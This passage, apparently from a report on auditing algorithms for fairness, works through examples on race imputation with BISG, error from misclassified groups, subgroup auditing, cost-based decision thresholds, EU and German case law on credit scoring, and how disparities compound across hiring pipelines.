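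The way an auditor measures group membership can change the result of an audit. Suppose 1,000 applicants identify as members of group B, but recruiters see only 600 of them as members. The recruiters select 20 percent of the people they see as B and 40 percent of everyone else. If the auditor sorts applicants by how recruiters see them, the impact ratio is 0.50, which describes how the recruiters behave. If the auditor sorts them by self-identification to see how people who identify as B fare, the group's selection rate is 28 percent and the ratio is 0.70.

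Membership can also change, sometimes because of the decisions being audited. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which people who had lost a job or gone to prison were more likely to "darken" their reported race in later surveys. If a court asked defendants about their race after sentencing, its sentences could therefore have influenced their answers.

### Whether sex and race are separable traits

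Some researchers want fairness criteria to be based on causal questions, such as whether a university would have admitted a woman if she had been a man. Their standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. The gap arose because women applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into, and it disappeared within departments. A causal model of this case has a direct arrow from sex to admission and a second path through choice of department. To find the direct effect of sex, the analyst holds the department fixed and changes the applicant's sex in the model.

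Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this calculation rests on a mistaken view of what sex is. It depends on "modularity", meaning that an analyst can change one arrow in the model and leave the rest as it was. Sex would then have to mean the same thing even if women and men applied to mathematics departments equally often. In their view, patterns such as differences in what women and men apply for are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a society, so removing them changes the category.

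They compare sex with religion. Attending Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, rather than causes or effects of being Catholic. If all Catholics started attending Saturday services at a temple instead, it would be odd to keep calculating the effects of "being Catholic" as though nothing else had changed.

They also compare sex discrimination with discrimination against people with attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but the rejection does not add to a wider pattern of disadvantage, because nobody steers children with attached earlobes away from mathematics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the social patterns that a causal model removes.

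This argument most damages criteria that require imagining a change in a person's sex or race. Demographic parity and equalized odds don't require this, since they only compare groups as they are. But the argument still matters to an auditor who uses them, because comparing men and women within each department presupposes that the choice of department is not part of the complaint. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't claim to have shown that Berkeley discriminated, which would also require a moral theory of which treatment is wrongful.

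The usual reply is that measuring a disparity requires sorting people somehow. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, write that there is "nothing fair about racial categories", but they also think a system blind to race will reproduce racial inequality. They propose that software find "race-like" groups from patterns of segregation. Hanna and colleagues object that race affects people through the categories others actually use, and that groups based on where people live may not suit a study of employment or criminal justice. They would keep the existing categories, explain the choice of measure and, if possible, collect several measures.

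Hanna and colleagues also point out that some problems are visible without racial data. They cite a survey of 13 American jurisdictions with predictive policing systems. In nine of them, the systems had taken in data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices.

### Estimating race from a surname and address

Even an auditor who has chosen to define race by self-identification may not have that data. American law generally bars lenders from asking about race for credit cards, car loans and student loans, but requires them to record it for mortgages. Health plans often lack the information too. Regulators and researchers therefore estimate race, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over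 car loans in 2013. Meta uses it to estimate users' race in its advertising system, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*.

For one applicant and two groups, the method works as follows.

1. Look up the surname in a census table. Suppose 70 percent of people with this surname belong to group B and 30 percent to group A.
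2. Look up the neighbourhood. Suppose 2 in every 100,000 members of B live there, and 10 in every 100,000 members of A.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group, which gives 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for B and 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 for A.
4. Divide each result by their sum. The applicant has a 32 percent chance of belonging to B and a 68 percent chance of belonging to A.

In symbols, for group r, surname s and neighbourhood g,

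P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

where the sum runs over all groups r′. The formula assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, note that this fails when relatives with the same surname live near each other. The method also needs a table of surnames by race, which few countries have. *ℓBISG* (2026) offers a version that works from lists of names associated with each group instead.

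In Florida data cited by *STRATA* (2025), BISG misclassified 15.1 percent of voters overall and 99 percent of those in the "Other" category. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, tested a version that also uses first names on voter files from six southern states, where voters report their own race. This version correctly classified 64.8 percent of Asian men but 55.2 percent of Asian women, and 85.8 percent of Hispanic men but 79.0 percent of Hispanic women.

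Marriage explains much of the difference, because many women take their husband's surname. Dasanaike studied women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and shared the new one with a man of another race. The method correctly identified 10.9 percent of the Hispanic women in this group from their current surname and 50.6 percent from their previous one. Asian and Hispanic women who share the surname of a partner of another race also differ politically from other women of their race, so the errors do not average out. A standard method for correcting such estimates nearly doubled the gap in party preference between Asian men and women.

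### What misassignment does to a measured gap

Suppose two groups, A and B, have 1,000 applicants each, and an employer selects 40 percent of A and 20 percent of B. An auditor's proxy assigns 20 percent of each group to the other, and these errors are unrelated to the employer's decisions.

| | True members of A | True members of B | Measured selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 800 (320 selected) | 200 (40 selected) | 36% |
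| Labelled B | 200 (80 selected) | 800 (160 selected) | 24% |

The measured gap is 12 percentage points, although the true gap is 20. Each labelled group is a mixture of the two real ones, which makes the rates more alike. In general, if x is the share of people labelled A who really belong to B, and y is the share of people labelled B who really belong to A,

measured gap = true gap × (1 − x − y)

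Here x and y are both 0.2, so the measured gap is 60 percent of the true one. An auditor who knew x and y could divide the measured 12 points by 0.6 to recover the true 20.

The distortion is worse for a small minority. If A has 9,000 applicants and B has 1,000, the same error rate puts 1,800 members of A into the group labelled B, where they outnumber the 800 members of B who are labelled correctly. The measured rates are then 39.5 percent for A and 33.8 percent for B. The true impact ratio is 0.50, but the measured ratio is 0.86, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Xin and colleagues generalize this result to the regressions that regulators use, and show that estimates can shrink towards the majority group even when the proxy is accurate overall.

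Errors in inferred group membership are often related to the decision, however, and then the measured gap can be too large. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bank that serves two neighbourhoods. The richer one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the bank approves them all. The poorer one has 30 from A and 70 from B, and the bank rejects them all. The true approval rates are 70 percent for A and 30 percent for B. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group in their neighbourhood will measure 100 percent for A and zero for B, so a gap of 40 points becomes 100.

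In their other example, the bank favours group B within each neighbourhood:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Richer neighbourhood | 70 applicants, 70% approved | 30 applicants, 80% approved |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 30 applicants, 20% approved | 70 applicants, 30% approved |

The true gap is 10 points in A's favour (55 percent against 45 percent), but labelling by neighbourhood gives a gap of 46 points. Chen and colleagues also studied a weighted estimate, in which every applicant from the richer neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person from A and 0.3 of a person from B. This gives the correct 40 points in their first example and 18 points in this one.

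The weighted estimate is unbiased if the decision is unrelated to group membership among people with the same proxy values. This holds when a model makes the decision alone and the proxy includes everything the model uses. It is much less likely to hold when a loan officer has met the applicants. If the officer favours group A over group B among applicants from the same neighbourhood, the weighted estimate understates the gap.

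Chen and colleagues compared both methods with self-reported race in about 17 million American mortgage applications, using only location as the proxy. Assigning people to groups overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. The size of the overstatement depended on the probability required to assign someone to a group. Raising that threshold from 50 to 90 percent left 63 percent of applicants out of the comparison, up from 6.5 percent.

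### The gaps that remain possible

Instead of choosing one estimate, an auditor can calculate every gap that fits the data. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) consider one dataset that links addresses to decisions and another that links addresses to race, with neither linking race to decisions. They prove that even unlimited data of this kind generally can't determine the gap, unless proxies such as addresses perfectly predict the group or the outcome, or the auditor adds strong assumptions.

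The data do set limits. If a share a of a neighbourhood's applicants belongs to A, and the bank approves a share s of all its applicants, then the share who both belong to A and get a loan lies between

max(0, a + s − 1) and min(a, s)

In the last example, the bank approves 73 of the richer neighbourhood's 100 applicants. Seventy of those applicants belong to A, so between 43 and 70 of the approvals went to members of A. In the poorer neighbourhood, where the bank approves 27 people, between 0 and 27 of the approvals went to members of A. The bank therefore approved between 43 and 97 of A's 100 applicants, and B's 100 applicants received the rest of the 100 approvals. The gap could be anything from 14 points in B's favour to 94 points in A's favour.

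Better proxies narrow the range. If each neighbourhood were 95 percent one group, and the bank approved 50 of 100 applicants in A's neighbourhood and 30 of 100 in B's, the gap would be between 10 and 30 points. An auditor could then report a disparity without knowing anyone's race. But when Kallus and colleagues applied the method to 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies, the ranges were wide and included zero. The data had no surnames, so they could not use BISG, which might have narrowed the ranges.

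### Permission to collect the data in the EU

Asking people directly would avoid most of these problems, but the law may restrict it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin and health. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for testing high-risk systems for bias. The EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which it published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

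The new Article 4a provides a specific legal basis for using special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The law firm DLA Piper explains that providers of high-risk AI systems may do this only as far as strictly necessary and must meet a list of safeguards in full. One requirement is that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the same objective effectively. A provider might support that claim by showing that the other data leaves a range of possible gaps that includes zero.

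The European Commission originally proposed making it easier for providers and deployers of all AI systems to use sensitive data. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the requirement that such use be strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported, and the final agreement reinstated that standard, according to Mondaq. The same regulation postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Many companies therefore may use sensitive data to test for bias well before they have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Their records will still have gaps, because applicants can decline to answer.

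### Subgroups that an audit can miss

An auditor with complete and accurate records still has to choose which groups to compare. Suppose a firm has 400 applicants, each of whom is a man or a woman and belongs to a "blue" or a "green" group.

| | Blue | Green | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 of 100 selected | 0 of 100 selected | 50% |
| Women | 0 of 100 selected | 100 of 100 selected | 50% |
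| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | |

A hiring classifier can satisfy demographic parity for sex and for colour and still reject every green man and every blue woman. In 2018 Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a desired result. A regression with one term for sex and one for colour would not detect it either, because neither has any effect on average, so the auditor has to include a term for the combination.

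Subgroup auditing checks a whole family of groups, such as every combination of the recorded attributes. In the version that Kearns and colleagues proposed for demographic parity, every subgroup g must satisfy

(share of applicants in g) × |selection rate in g − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

where γ is the largest violation the auditor will accept. For green men this comes to 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. Multiplying by size prevents a chance result in a tiny group from failing the audit, but it also allows severe treatment of small groups. If a group makes up 1 percent of applicants and none of them is successful, it adds only 0.005 to the measure when the overall selection rate is 50 percent.

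The number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of attributes. With ten yes-or-no attributes, each of which a subgroup may require, exclude or ignore, there are 59,048 combinations. Testing each one at the usual 5 percent significance level would produce about 2,950 false alarms, on average, for a perfectly fair employer. There are 1,024 combinations that specify all ten attributes, so 10,000 applicants would provide about ten people for each. With ten people and a true selection rate of 50 percent, the standard error of the estimated rate is 16 percentage points.

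Software can search for the worst-treated subgroup without testing each one. It trains a model to predict the employer's decisions from the protected attributes, and any simple rule that predicts them well describes a subgroup that is treated unusually well or badly. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to a learning problem that is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple kinds of subgroup. Practical methods use heuristics that often work but can miss violations.

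Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies the same idea to scores. It requires a score to be approximately calibrated within every sufficiently large subgroup on a list.

Suppose 70 percent of blue men and green women are qualified, compared with 30 percent of green men and blue women, and a model gives everyone a score of 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated for men, women, blue people and green people, but it is wrong by 20 percentage points for every combination. A multicalibration algorithm looks for such a subgroup, shifts its members' scores towards the true average and repeats until it finds no large error. If a correction moves a share m of the population by Δ, it reduces the mean squared error by m × Δ². The error can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

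Here the corrected scores are 0.7 and 0.3. Unlike many fairness corrections, this one makes the model more accurate, reducing the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.21. But if the employer interviews everyone who scores above 0.5, it still selects every blue man and green woman and nobody else, as in the table above. Multicalibration removes errors in the scores of subgroups but does not remove real differences in their base rates. It also requires a correct target, and finding the errors is as hard in the worst case as subgroup auditing.

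### Decisions that affect two people

Some decisions affect people from more than one group. When a platform wrongly removes a harmless post, it harms the author and the people who wanted to read the post. When it leaves up an abusive post, the main victim is usually the person the post attacks.

Suppose members of groups A and B each write 100 abusive posts, half of them aimed at A and half at B. A classifier catches 95 percent of the abuse aimed at A and 65 percent of the abuse aimed at B, whoever wrote it. An auditor who sorts the posts by author will find a true positive rate of 80 percent for both groups, while one who sorts them by target will find a gap of 30 percentage points.

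Bakalar and colleagues say a product's designers have to decide how to balance different people's interests, based on what the product is for, before anyone measures the classifier. They recommend listing the harms and benefits for each subgroup and deciding openly which to prioritise. For abusive posts, there is a strong case for auditing by the target's group as well as the author's, since missed abuse mainly harms the target. This may be harder, because the platform knows which account published a post but may have to guess whom it attacks and which group that person belongs to.

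## From a score to a decision

A score affects people only when someone uses it to make a decision. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024), in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, argue that a prediction model is therefore neither fair nor unfair by itself, because fairness concerns the consequences for people's lives. On their account, the COMPAS scores did not discriminate against anyone until judges used them.

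Fairness research often treats two roles as one, the prediction-modeler and the decision-maker. The modeler estimates something unknown, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, and can later compare the estimate with what happened. The decision-maker chooses what to do with the estimate. Later events can't show that this choice was accurate, because its quality depends on what the decision-maker was trying to achieve and how the choice affected people. At a bank, the modeler may be an outside software company and the decision-maker a manager who knows little about how the model works.

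The interest rate on a loan shows how much the decision adds to the prediction. Suppose a bank earns r on every euro it lends if the borrower repays, and loses the whole euro otherwise. If p is the probability of repayment, lending is profitable on average when

p × r > 1 − p, which means p > 1 / (1 + r)

A bank that earns 25 percent over the life of a loan should lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80 percent, while a bank that earns 10 percent should require a chance above 91 percent. Suppose both banks buy the same score, which is perfectly calibrated for two groups of 1,000 applicants.

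| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 95% chance of repaying | 400 | 200 |
| Applicants with an 85% chance | 200 | 400 |
| Applicants with a 60% chance | 400 | 400 |
| Approved by the bank requiring 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Approved by the bank requiring 91% | 40% | 20% |

The first bank satisfies demographic parity exactly and comes within a percentage point of equal opportunity. The second has an impact ratio of 0.50 and approves 48 percent of the people in A who would repay, but only 25 percent of those in B. A third bank could use the same score but require 80 percent from A and 91 percent from B, which would be open discrimination.

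Developers often try to make a model fair by changing its training data or adding a constraint to its training. Scantamburlo and colleagues point out that this works only if the decision-maker will apply a rule fixed in advance, which they consider unrealistic in many cases. They would let the decision-maker choose the fairness criterion and require the modeler to supply the information needed to apply it. The modeler would still have considerable responsibility, because a score that is wrong about one group will mislead every bank that buys it, and the banks may be unable to correct it.

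### The threshold that minimises harm

The bank's threshold is a case of a general rule. Let a false positive cost 1 and a false negative cost c, so that c is the cost of a false negative relative to a false positive. For a patient who has cancer with probability p, chemotherapy has an expected cost of 1 − p, because it is unnecessary if the patient is healthy. Withholding it has an expected cost of c × p. A doctor who wants to minimise harm should treat the patient when

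c × p > 1 − p, which means p > 1 / (1 + c)

For the bank, c equals r, because turning away a good borrower forgoes r and lending to a bad one loses 1.

Bakalar and colleagues apply the rule to invented patients. Their doctor considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy, so c = 4 and the threshold is 20 percent.

| Risk of cancer | Women (with cancer) | Men (with cancer) | Decision |
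|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | Don't treat |
| 17% | 6 (1) | 12 (2) | Don't treat |
| 25% | 8 (2) | 4 (1) | Treat |
| 50% | 10 (5) | 6 (3) | Treat |

The doctor misses 2 of the 9 cancers among women and 3 of the 7 among men, which gives false negative rates of 22 and 43 percent. The doctor applies the same rule to everyone, but a larger share of the men with cancer are in the low-risk categories.

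The doctor could nearly equalise the two rates by no longer treating the women at 25 percent risk. This would spare six healthy women chemotherapy but leave two more women with untreated cancer, which is worse for women as a group when c = 4. The false negative rate for women would rise to 44 percent, and no man would benefit. Treating the men at 17 percent risk would find two more cancers but give ten men unnecessary chemotherapy, which is also a net loss. The formula contains neither the base rate nor the spread of risk within a group, so 20 percent is the best threshold for both groups.

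The best thresholds can differ between groups if the harms of errors do. If the cancer were more aggressive in women, so that c was 6 for them, their threshold would fall to 14 percent and the doctor would also treat the women at 17 percent risk. Their false negative rate would drop to 11 percent, so the gap between women and men would widen even though each group was getting the treatment that was best for it.

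Bakalar and colleagues conclude from this that if each kind of error is equally bad whichever group it affects, the system should act at the same probability for every group. This principle does not specify how bad each error is. In their example of a spam filter, where the two errors harm different people, the platform might count a false positive as ten times worse than a false negative. Then c is 0.1, and the platform should remove a post only when the probability of spam exceeds 91 percent. Another platform could reasonably choose a different ratio.

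### Inferring the costs from the decisions

Many organisations have never chosen a cost ratio, and their thresholds come from habit, rules of thumb or mistakes. An auditor can infer a cost ratio from the system's decisions, but has to distinguish two thresholds. The decision threshold is the score at which the system acts. The implied threshold, also used in the test of human reviewers, is the actual probability of the outcome at that score. The two are equal if the score is calibrated.

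Suppose a platform removes every post that scores above 0.7. Among posts that score almost exactly 0.7, 70 percent of those by members of group A break the rules, compared with 50 percent of those by members of group B. The platform has one decision threshold and two implied thresholds. If q is the implied threshold, rearranging the earlier formula gives

c = (1 − q) / q

This is 0.43 for A and 1 for B. The platform behaves as if an abusive post left online were as bad as a wrongful removal when the author belongs to B, but less than half as bad when the author belongs to A. If nobody intended that, the model probably overestimates the risk of B's posts.

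Hardly any posts score exactly 0.7, so an auditor has to estimate q from posts with nearby scores. Counting how many posts between 0.65 and 0.75 break the rules would give too low an estimate on most platforms, because low scores are much more common than high ones and most of the sample would come from the bottom of that range. Bakalar and colleagues instead fit a straight line to the posts in the range, giving more weight to those closest to the cutoff, and use the line's value at 0.7. They call the result the "prevalence at the threshold".

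The inference is less exact when there are only a few levels of risk. In another version of the cancer example, the doctor treats women whose risk is at least 25 percent and men whose risk is at least 17 percent. Bakalar and colleagues infer a cost ratio of 3 for women and 5 for men, but the decisions about women are consistent with any ratio from 3 to 5, and those about men with any ratio from 5 to 9. A doctor with a ratio of exactly 5 for everybody would be indifferent about treating patients at 17 percent risk, and might happen to treat only the men. The method also assumes that the decision-maker is minimising some cost, so it may attribute a purpose to a muddled system that never had one.

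### Easy cases far from the threshold

Easy cases distort a model's error rates just as they distort those of human reviewers. Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 harmless posts that look borderline, and the platform wrongly removes 100 from each group. Group A also writes 1,000 birthday greetings and group B writes 9,000, all of which stay up. The false positive rate is 5 percent for A and 1 percent for B, even though the platform treated both groups' borderline posts the same way.

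If a platform promised to equalise false negative rates, users could exploit this to gain leniency by behaving worse. Suppose some users write 100 subtly abusive posts and the platform misses 20 of them. If they add 100 crude insults, all of which the platform catches, their false negative rate falls from 20 to 10 percent. To bring it back to 20 percent while still catching the insults, the platform would have to leave up 40 of the subtle posts instead of 20.

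Base rates have a similar effect. When the implied threshold is the same for both groups, the group with the higher base rate usually has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Bakalar and colleagues note exceptions, mostly when scores form several separate clusters. Equalising the error rates on a platform therefore usually means being more lenient towards the group that posts more bullying, as if bullying by its members did less harm. The COMPAS figures follow the same pattern, so the gap in error rates is weak evidence that the tool held Black defendants to a different standard.

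### Why unequal error rates may still matter

In the example, a man with cancer has a 43 percent chance of going untreated, compared with 22 percent for a woman with cancer. He could reasonably object that this violates equal opportunity, even if the doctor has minimised total harm. Hardt and colleagues argued when they proposed that criterion that requiring equal error rates moves the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to improve the predictions.

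This reply is strongest where the system knows less about one group. In the earlier example of noisy interview transcripts, strong candidates from the group with noisier transcripts were much less likely to be selected. Comparing implied thresholds would not reveal this problem, but comparing error rates would.

It also matters who bears the errors. The argument for a single threshold is most persuasive in medicine, because either mistake harms the same patient. In pretrial detention, a false positive harms the defendant and a false negative harms a member of the public. A threshold that minimises total harm may then cause most of the wrongful detentions to fall on one group, whose members get little in return. Bakalar and colleagues allow for part of this concern, since a court could give more weight to false positives for people whom a prison record would harm more. But someone who cares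 about how errors are distributed, as well as how many there are, can't express the whole objection as a ratio of harms.

The cancer example is a good reason not to equalise error rates by moving thresholds when that leaves one group worse off and nobody better off. The gap in error rates is still a good reason to look for a test that detects more cancers in men. Bakalar and colleagues take a similar position, recommending that developers investigate the causes of a measured disparity, such as missing data or a badly chosen target, before adjusting the model.

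The paper lists all 14 authors as affiliated with Facebook, the company whose systems they were assessing. Anyone can check their algebra, but the choice of test matters to the company, because a platform can pass a test of implied thresholds while wrongly removing a much larger share of one group's posts than of another's. The paper's worked examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how Facebook's own systems performed.

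### One score with several users

Credit bureaus sell scores to banks, landlords and phone companies, which have different costs and so use different cutoffs. In the lending example, an auditor who tested the score at a cutoff of 80 percent would have found equal approval rates for A and B, and a bank with a cutoff of 91 percent could have cited that audit while approving A at twice the rate of B. Calibration at every score, however, carries over from one user to the next, as long as their applicants are similar.

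Merging scores, however, can break even calibration. Suppose two bureaus each give half of the applicants in each group a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, and each bureau's scores are calibrated in both groups. A lender averages the two scores. The bureaus hold the same records on members of A and always agree about them, but they hold different records on members of B, and their mistakes there are unrelated.

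| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of 0.9 | 50% | 30% |
| Average score of 0.7 or more | 50% | 70% |
| Share who repay among those averaging 0.9 | 90% | 97% |

A strict lender will approve fewer members of B and a lenient one will approve more, though either bureau's score alone would have produced equal approval rates. An average of 0.9 also understates the chances of B's members, because two independent favourable reports are stronger evidence than the same report twice. Neither bureau could detect this from its own scores. Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that measuring components separately may miss problems that arise only from their interaction, and that no best practice yet exists for measuring fairness in combined models.

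### A gap that an audit could not confirm

Auditors therefore need to test the decisions themselves, but they may have too few cases to do so. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) audits MTikGuard, an academic system that flags TikTok videos unsuitable for children. MTikGuard extracts speech and on-screen text from a video, shortens the text to a fixed length, encodes text and images separately, and combines the two into a decision. Subasi and Chudziak rebuilt the system from its published description and used a test set of 790 videos to compare how it treats videos in different languages.

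The largest gap in false positive rates was 7.97 percentage points, between videos in English and videos whose language the software could not identify. A false positive rate counts only harmless videos, and there were 58 of those in the two groups:

| Language | All videos | Harmless videos | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 482 | 142 | 14 | 9.9% |
| English | 234 | 46 | 4 | 8.7% |
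| Unidentified | 74 | 12 | 2 | 16.7% |

With one fewer false positive, the unidentified group's false positive rate would have been 8.3 percent, slightly below the rate for English. The p-value was 0.59, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 59 percent of the time if the system treated both groups alike. But this is very weak evidence of equal treatment, because Subasi and Chudziak estimated that a test on so few videos would detect a real gap of the observed size only about 11 percent of the time. For the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap, the unidentified group's false positive rate would have had to be about 45 to 50 percent.

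The earlier stages gave clearer results because they used every video. The system keeps only the first 64 "word pieces" of text, the fragments that language software splits words into. Vietnamese needs 6.9 percent more of them per character, so the typical Vietnamese video kept 57.4 percent of its text and the typical English one 76.2 percent. This difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). A second model could identify the language group far better than chance from the encoded text, but not from the encoded images.

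These results mostly concern a different comparison from the one that showed the gap in decisions, so they do not establish what caused that gap. Vietnamese lost more text than English, but the false positive rates for the two languages differed by only 1.2 points. Subasi and Chudziak did not retrain the system with a longer text limit, so they could not tell whether the lost text changed any decision. The later stages may compensate for the loss, or the test set may be too small to show the harm. Their audit does give a practical reason to report how many people or items each fairness test used, since "790 videos" would have misled readers about the amount of evidence on decisions.

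### When EU law treats the score as the decision

The distinction between a prediction and a decision has legal consequences in Europe. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. After a woman's loan application failed, she asked SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that it only made predictions and that the bank made the decision.

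The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), its first opportunity to interpret Article 22 (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). It held that producing a score is itself a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with someone. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

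The judges were concerned about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, the bureau would have no duty to explain its score under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank generally lacked the information to explain it. Under the ruling, Article 22 prohibits this kind of scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Safeguards apply even then, including the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision.

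This seems to contradict Scantamburlo and colleagues, but the court also looked at how people use the score. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that almost always follows it, but only as information at a bank that gives it little weight. A later section discusses how much weight staff give to scores in practice.

A second ruling, in 2025, addressed what the bureau must explain. A phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although information the bureau later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The CJEU held that the bureau must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it, but telling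 her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests case by case.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these principles to SCHUFA on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that SCHUFA won its appeals in four cases, which now go back to a court in Dresden. But the judges held that if a score determined whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against each other. They doubted whether this duty covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves and which no bank uses to make decisions.

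The legal test may leave people with little information until a score has harmed them. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), warns that the judgments set a dangerous course, even though SCHUFA is already replacing the scoring model at issue. Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a new provision on scoring, took effect on 20 November 2026. The provision creates an exception to the prohibition in Article 22, according to *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a position paper by the Datenschutzkonferenz, the body of Germany's data protection authorities. Scores that fall outside Article 22 still need a legal basis under the GDPR's general rules.

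None of this sets a statistical standard of fairness. The CJEU said that a national law authorising automated decisions must require measures to prevent discriminatory effects, but it did not say which error rates or approval rates a bureau should compare. A rejected applicant may learn that her address lowered her score, and can contest the decision on that basis. To find out whether the score lowers a whole group's approval rate, someone would need the decisions of the banks that bought the score.

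## Decisions made in stages

Few employers hire based on a score alone. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) divides hiring into sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes a public employment agency in Barcelona that works in seven stages. In *Fair Pipelines* (2017), Bower, Strauss and colleagues call such a process a filtering pipeline if each stage makes a yes-or-no decision and only the people who pass go on to the next.

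In other pipelines, later decision-makers see more than whether a person passed the previous stage. A parole board, for example, can see the person's earlier risk score and sentence.

### How small gaps multiply

Suppose a firm uses a CV screen, a test and an interview. At each stage, 50 percent of the remaining candidates from group A pass, compared with 45 percent of those from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio of the stage | Impact ratio so far |
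|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 8,000 | | |
| Pass the CV screen | 4,000 | 3,600 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pass the test | 2,000 | 1,620 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Pass the interview | 1,000 | 729 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

A group's overall selection rate is the product of its pass rates at each stage, so the overall impact ratio is the product of the stage ratios. If three stages each have a ratio of 0.90, the overall ratio is about 0.73, which is below the four-fifths threshold even though each stage is above it. If a different supplier provides each stage, all three could truthfully report a ratio of 0.90, and none would have the data to see that the whole process falls below the threshold.

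Gaps in opposite directions at different stages cancel in the same way. Bower and colleagues imagine a company with 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, equally qualified on average, which interviews 20 people and hires 2. If it makes minority applicants three times as likely to get an interview and then hires without a preference, it will interview 5 of them and hire 0.5 on average. If it interviews without a preference and applies the same threefold preference when hiring, it will interview only 2 of them but still hire 0.5 on average. They suggest the public may find a preference at the interview stage easier to accept. But if the company prefers minority applicants for interviews and its interviewers then favour majority candidates three to one when hiring, the average number of minority hires falls to 0.2, the same as with no preference at either stage.

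A later stage can't always compensate for an earlier one, because it can only choose among the people who are left. If the CV screen lets through only one minority candidate, the interviewers can hire at most one.

### When the stages measure different things

Impact ratios ignore qualifications, so Bower and colleagues asked whether equal opportunity carries through a pipeline. Let Y = 1 mean that an applicant is fit for the job, I = 1 that the applicant gets an interview, and H = 1 that the applicant gets the job. Since nobody gets the job without an interview, the multiplication rule of probability gives

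P(H = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(I = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) × P(H = 1 | I = 1, Y = 1, A = a)

Dividing this by the same equation for group b shows that the ratio of the groups' true positive rates is the product of the ratios at the two stages. If fit applicants from B are 0.9 times as likely as those from A to get an interview, and 0.9 times as likely to get the job after one, they are 0.81 times as likely to get the job overall. If both stage ratios are 1, the whole pipeline satisfies equal opportunity.

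The proof requires the firm to judge candidates at both stages by their fitness for the job. A CV screen is normally meant to find people with good CVs, which is a different target. Bower and colleagues give the example of a capable candidate who never had guidance on writing a résumé.

In this example, all 100 applicants from each group are fit for the job. The screen passes everyone whose CV meets its standard, and the interviewers recognise everyone who can do the job.

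| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
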